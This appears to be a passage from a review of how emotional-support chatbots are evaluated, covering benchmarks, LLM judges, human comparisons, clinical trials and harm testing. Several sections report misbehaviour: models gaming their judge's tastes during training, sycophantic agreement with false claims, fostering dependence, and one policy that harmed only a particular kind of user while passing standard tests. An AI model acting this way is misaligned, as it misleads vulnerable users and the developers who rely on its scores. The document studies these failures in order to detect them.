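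Separate scores were useful here because they distinguished chatbots that had similar averages but different faults. In English, GPT-4 scored 73.7 out of 100 for information and 36.4 for human-likeness. ChatCounselor, a smaller model trained on real counselling, scored 65.0 and 65.2. GPT-4 gave plenty of advice, but the annotators disliked its tendency to list suggestions after a stock phrase of sympathy.

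Zhao and colleagues also checked whether these ratings agree with those of the people who had talked to the chatbots. The correlation was 0.45 for overall preference, much better than for word overlap, but only 0.09 for empathy. They suggest that most of the chatbots were about equally good at comforting, which would leave little difference to detect. Even so, a developer can't learn much from this test about whether training has made a chatbot more empathetic.

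Human ratings are expensive, so ESC-Eval used the ones it collected to train an automatic scorer, ESC-RANK. The table compares ESC-RANK with GPT-4 on human ratings that were not used in training. Each range covers the results for English and Chinese conversations.

| Scorer | Same score as the annotators, average of all qualities | Same score, overall preference | Within one point, overall preference |
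|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-RANK | 71% | 55–58% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 32–36% | 2% | 15–17% |

GPT-4's overall rating differed from the annotators' by at least two points in more than four out of five conversations, which is too regular to be random noise. Zhao and colleagues think that GPT-4 overrated text that resembled its own, including the lists of suggestions that people found mechanical. Overrating every chatbot equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but overrating lists would favor the chatbots that use them more.

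ESC-RANK may be less reliable for newer chatbots, because its training and test ratings came from the same 14 chatbots, none newer than 2024. Allowing an error of one point is also generous on such a short scale.

### Difficult social situations: EQ-Bench3

EQ-Bench3 tests more than a model's ability to comfort people. In its role-play tasks, the model deals with situations such as a quarrel between partners or tension at work. Before each message, it must write down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling, and afterwards it reviews how it did. In its analysis tasks, the model reads a transcript and explains what is going on between the people in it.

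An LLM judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, then scores the results in either of two ways, which EQ-Bench describes as follows:

| | Rubric score | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge does | Scores each task on several criteria from 0 to 20, converted to a total out of 100 | Compares two models' answers to the same task |
| What the result means | How well the model met the criteria | How the model ranks against the others tested |
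| Judging cost per model | About $1.50 for each pass through the tasks | $10 to $20 |
| Main weakness | Separates the best models poorly | Depends on which other models are in the comparison |

The program shortens long answers for the comparisons to limit any preference for length. It usually leaves them uncut for the rubric, so they might still have an advantage there.

The comparisons in EQ-Bench3 use eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and "appropriate validation and/or challenge". The last of these makes the benchmark somewhat harder to pass by flattery than a test of warmth alone.

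EQ-Bench3 may suit some training methods better than others because it has models write their thoughts before each message. Most of PERM's gain on the benchmark, for example, came from rewarding the analysis that its policy writes before replying. Some of that gain may therefore reflect better thoughts, which the person seeking support would never read.

### The same chatbots under different judges

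Scores on both kinds of LLM-run test depend on which model does the judging. Huang and colleagues, who developed CARE, tested several older systems with three judges, and their results show how much the choice of judge can matter. All the systems start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A success on SentientBench means the seeker's emotion score reached its maximum. EMPA's index is its overall score.

| Test and system | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
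|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench successes, RLVER | 22.0% | 23.7% | 0% |
| SentientBench successes, MICA | 55.7% | 68.3% | 5.7% |
| SentientBench average score, untrained | 9.1 | 7.6 | 31.9 |
| SentientBench average score, RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| EMPA index, untrained | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| EMPA index, RLVER | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| EMPA index, MICA | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 |

Huang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the strictest judge by success rate, and RLVER had no successes under it. But GPT-5.5 also gave RLVER its highest average score. This happened because GPT-5.5 seldom used the ends of the scale. It classed only 36% of the untrained model's conversations as failures, while the other judges classed 88% and 91% as failures. A success rate counts only conversations scored at the top of the scale, so a judge that avoids extreme scores can reduce it to zero without giving the chatbot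 a lower average score.

On EMPA, the conclusion also depends on the judge. MICA led the untrained model by 37 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, by 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about 2.5 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 gap is similar to the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance. RLVER clearly beat the untrained model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge but scored slightly below it with the other two.

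The choice of test also matters, and a paper that used only one could have presented either Kardia-R1 or PERM as a success or a failure. Kardia-R1 did much better than the untrained model on SentientBench under every judge, yet came last on both EQ-Bench3 and EMPA under every judge. PERM, by contrast, was barely distinguishable from the untrained model on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but beat it by 6.5 points on EQ-Bench3.

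RLVER's gains look smaller on a test it wasn't trained for. Its best version gained 66 points on SentientBench, but when Wang and colleagues tested RLVER's released model on EQ-Bench3 in their work on PERM, it beat the untrained model by only 1.7 points. They also ran the untrained model eight times, and its best result was 1.5 points above its usual score, so luck alone could produce most of such a gain. Huang and colleagues found differences of 1.7, 0.6 and −0.1 points under their three judges.

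RLVER's small gains on EQ-Bench3 suggest that the model learned something narrower than general empathy. They don't show that the training failed to improve emotional support, because EQ-Bench3 covers skills, such as mediating conflicts, that the training did not include.

Scores from different papers are not comparable even when the test and the chatbot have the same names. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.1 on EQ-Bench3 in the PERM study and between 32.1 and 43.4 in the CARE study.

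### When one kind of model simulates, rewards and grades

Testing becomes circular when the same language model, or a close relative, plays the seeker, supplies the reward and grades the final test. Any judge's score partly reflects the quality of the support and partly the judge's own taste, for instance for praise or for tidy phrasing. Training raises both parts:

change in score = change in quality + change in fit with the judge's taste

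Suppose an agent's score rises by 25 points during training, 5 from better support and 20 from adapting to the preferences of the judge used in training. Testing with the same judge would show the full gain of 25. Testing with a judge that had completely different preferences would show a gain of 5, and with one that shared half of them, 15. A developer who sees only the 25 can't tell how much of it would matter to a person.

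RLVER is the clearest case of overlap between the models used in training and testing, because DeepSeek-V3 had all three roles. MICA used Qwen3-235B in training and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its main test. CARE is in between because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored replies during training, and its larger relative DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the three test judges.

CARE was trained by a model related to the DeepSeek judge, but this doesn't seem to have inflated its result. On SentientBench, CARE beat MICA by 12 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 15 under Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 under GPT-5.5. If the DeepSeek judge had been biased towards CARE, the lead under that judge should have been the largest, not the smallest.

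However, changing the model does not remove the overlap between training and evaluation criteria. CARE's rewards cover the same cognitive, affective and proactive needs as EMPA, and its EMPA index reached 95.8 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 15.4 for the untrained model. MICA was also trained on these needs, so CARE's lead over MICA must have another cause. But both had an advantage on EMPA over systems whose rewards defined good support differently.

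Models from different companies may also share preferences. In *HEART*'s comparisons, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with each other 85.9% of the time but with people only 78.7% of the time. This gap could arise without a shared bias, because people agreed with each other only 79.5% of the time, and judges that make fewer random errors than people would also agree with each other more often. The cases where people had no consensus are more revealing. In those cases, agreement between people and the judges fell to 61.3%, and the judges tended to prefer warm replies that could have fitted any conversation.

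Other studies report similar agreement between LLM judges and people. The judge in *ESC-Judge* matched annotators with doctoral-level training in 83% to 86% of comparisons, excluding ties. In *ESC-Skills*, the GPT-5.4 judge and human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.65 for overall ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures support using LLM judges to find large differences between chatbots, but provide less support for using them to find the small differences that many training papers report, particularly once a policy has trained against a similar judge.

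### Blind comparisons by people

People can judge replies without sharing a language model's tastes if they don't know who wrote them. In *HEART*'s direct comparisons between language models and people, human raters chose the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

The people's responses were more varied than the models'. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while the people also challenged the seeker's view or openly named the tension in the conversation. This variety seems to have helped them with difficult seekers. In 20 conversations where the seeker was angry, distrustful or resistant, models that had beaten the average person elsewhere did only as well as the average person.

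*HEART* treats its results as a measure of perceived empathy, meaning how supportive a reply sounds to a reader. The raters were not the seekers, and they chose only the next message in a conversation. A slightly awkward reply that tells the seeker something unwelcome might lose this comparison but help more. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest because they work for Hippocratic AI, whose model, Polaris 4.0, came second in the ranking by LLM judges.

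Blind comparisons by people can overturn an automatic result, as they did with MICA's large lead over RLVER on SentientBench. These comparisons are most useful when they include the same chatbot before and after training, since a win against a competitor may come from a better starting model.

The person who had the conversation is an even better source. *AttuneBench* (2026) asked participants to talk to language models and record their emotions as they talked. It then had other models read the conversations, and scored the models on how well they recognised these emotions and how closely their assessments of the replies matched the participants'. According to the project's website, *How Well Do LLMs*, 12 participants supplied 200 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest composite score of 11 models, at 54.3.

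*AttuneBench* measures how well a model understands a conversation. A model could do well at this and still write poor replies, but an LLM judge needs that understanding, so the same method could show which models are fit to judge support. The benchmark's main limitation is its small number of participants, whose ways of expressing distress may not be typical.

### Scoring sessions like a therapist's

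Supervisors assess human therapists with competence scales. A trained rater observes a whole session and scores both general skills, such as understanding the client, and the use of particular techniques. Such a scale can also reveal faults in a chatbot that comparisons of single replies miss. For example, asking a client what evidence they have for a fear may be a good reply, but it achieves little if the chatbot then ignores the answer.

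*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale also used for human therapists. The chatbot could hold a basic therapeutic conversation and showed a great deal of empathy, but it was much less consistent at adapting cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) techniques to the individual user. *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?* (Perryman, 2026), written for the research charity MQ Mental Health, also reports that chatbots demonstrated some CBT skills, but unevenly.

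Most of the rewards used for emotional support target empathy, which chatbots already show. If their larger weakness is in choosing a technique and carrying it through, rewarding a warmer next reply won't correct it. PRMB, the benchmark of therapy cases, comes closer to addressing this because it uses whole courses of CBT, but it also scores one reply at a time.

A low score for technique matters less for a chatbot that offers only everyday support, because a friend can give that support without knowing CBT. The scale measures what the therapist did, so a high score doesn't prove that the client got better. The scores are also reliable only if raters apply the scale consistently, which the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study found difficult even after shared practice.

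### Therabot and the waiting list

Only a trial can show whether a chatbot makes people feel better than they would have felt otherwise. In a randomised trial, people are randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, so the groups should be similar at the start. A large difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot.

The best-known example is Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative AI mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. The trial (Heinz et al., 2025) enrolled adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or with a raised risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that symptoms fell more among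 people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list.

This trial is stronger evidence than any benchmark score because the participants had real symptoms. The waiting list also rules out recovery without help as the explanation. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst and then improve on their own, but this should happen equally in both groups.

When a trial compares a chatbot with a waiting list, participants know which group they are in. The chatbot group may improve because they expect to, because taking part gives them a daily routine, or because writing about a problem helps no matter who or what answers. Some people on the waiting list may put off other ways of getting better until their turn comes. Symptom questionnaires are sensitive to all of these effects because participants fill them in themselves.

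An active control avoids much of this problem by giving the comparison group something else to use, such as a self-help booklet or a simpler chatbot. Suppose symptom scores fall by 3 points on a waiting list, by 6 with a booklet and by 8 with a chatbot. The chatbot's measured benefit would be 5 points in a trial against the waiting list and 2 in a trial against the booklet. Both results would be correct. The first estimates the benefit to someone who would otherwise get no help, while the second comes closer to showing what the chatbot's conversation adds.

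If trial staff read the conversations and step in when something goes wrong, the measured benefit includes the effect of their work, and the same chatbot might be less safe without supervision.

### What twenty trials found

Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. This one used Hedges' g, which is approximately

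g = (average symptoms with the chatbot − average symptoms in the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for trials that have few participants. Negative values favour the chatbot.

| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Depression, with a more cautious calculation | not separately reported | −0.46 to 0.04 |
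| Anxiety | −0.14 | −0.31 to 0.02 |

An effect of −0.21 is small. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user would end up less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference would be about one point. The more cautious calculation allows for uncertainty about how much the trials' true effects differ, and its interval includes zero, so the benefit for depression may not be real. The result for anxiety is also compatible with no effect.

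According to the meta-analysis, about 63% of the variation between the trials' results was not due to chance. The average may therefore not reflect large differences in how much each chatbot helped, or in how much different groups of users benefited.

The trials were also weak. Fourteen of the 20 had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. Few followed participants for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

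Comparisons with other programs help separate the effect of conversation from the effect of taking part. Generative chatbots kept users more engaged and showed more empathy than rule-based ones, which follow a script. They had no advantage over other conversational programs in therapeutic alliance, the user's sense of working with the therapist towards shared goals. Yesil concludes that simpler platforms do equally well clinically, but a few weak trials that found no difference don't show that the treatments are equivalent.

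None of this tests a training reward. To do that, a trial would have to give one group the version of the chatbot from before the extra training and another group the version from after it, with everything else the same. The expected difference would be small, so the trial would need many participants. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group, and an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,600. This probably explains why researchers who train small models on simulated seekers compare them on benchmarks instead.

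### Tests that look for harm

Many of the usual tests would miss a chatbot that is kind in most conversations but dangerous in a few. ESC-Eval's seven original qualities do not include safety. EQ-Bench3's judge gives a safety score, but EQ-Bench displays it without counting it in the ranking. *HEART*'s scoring criteria for LLM judges include respect for safety, while its human raters simply chose the more natural and empathetic message.

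Harmful behaviour is easier to find with tests designed for it:

| Harm | Test that could reveal it | Why an ordinary test may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false or unfair claim | Messages that call for disagreement, scored by a grader that checks the claim | A simulated seeker who wants approval will reward the agreement |
| Missing a crisis | Messages from seekers at risk, repeated several times | Few ordinary conversations involve a crisis |
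| Encouraging dependence | Weeks of use, with a comparison group | The test ends after one conversation |
| Making some people worse | A trial that reports how many people got worse | The average can still improve |

Developers need to search deliberately for rare failures because random samples can easily miss them. In Sharma and colleagues' data from Claude, the most common kind of severe problem occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, and a developer would need at least 3,000 for a 95% chance. Writing test messages for dangerous situations is much more efficient, but it finds only dangers that somebody has thought of. Williams and colleagues' policy behaved badly only towards a particular kind of user, so standard tests of toxicity and flattery showed nothing unusual.

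A single run of a safety test isn't enough to assess an agent. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested emotional support chatbots five times under identical conditions. Even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a different conversation every time, even with its randomness setting at zero.

Chacón Sartori argues that developers should treat this inconsistency as a separate safety problem and not hide it by averaging the scores. Suppose one chatbot scores 8 in all five runs, and another scores 10, 10, 10, 8 and 2. Both average 8, but the second failed badly in one run. A developer who tested it only once would have had an 80% chance of missing that failure.

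What counts as a failure remains uncertain even when experts grade the replies. In Beikzadeh and colleagues' psychotherapy study, clinicians' agreement about which reply was safer was only slightly better than chance. A safety test therefore needs specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked if the seeker was in danger or gave them a way to reach help. PEER, for example, counted how many replies to a crisis pointed to outside help.

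Dependence takes longer to detect than a change in mood. A test like SentientBench would have recorded that users felt better after chatting with the warm chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' study, but it would have missed their growing sadness at parting from it and the lack of benefit after a month.

Trials can miss harm because they usually report averages. If 90 out of 100 people improve by 3 points and the other 10 get worse by 7, the group still improves by 2 points on average. Reporting how many participants got worse in the chatbot and comparison groups would show whether the chatbot had harmed some people even when the average improved.
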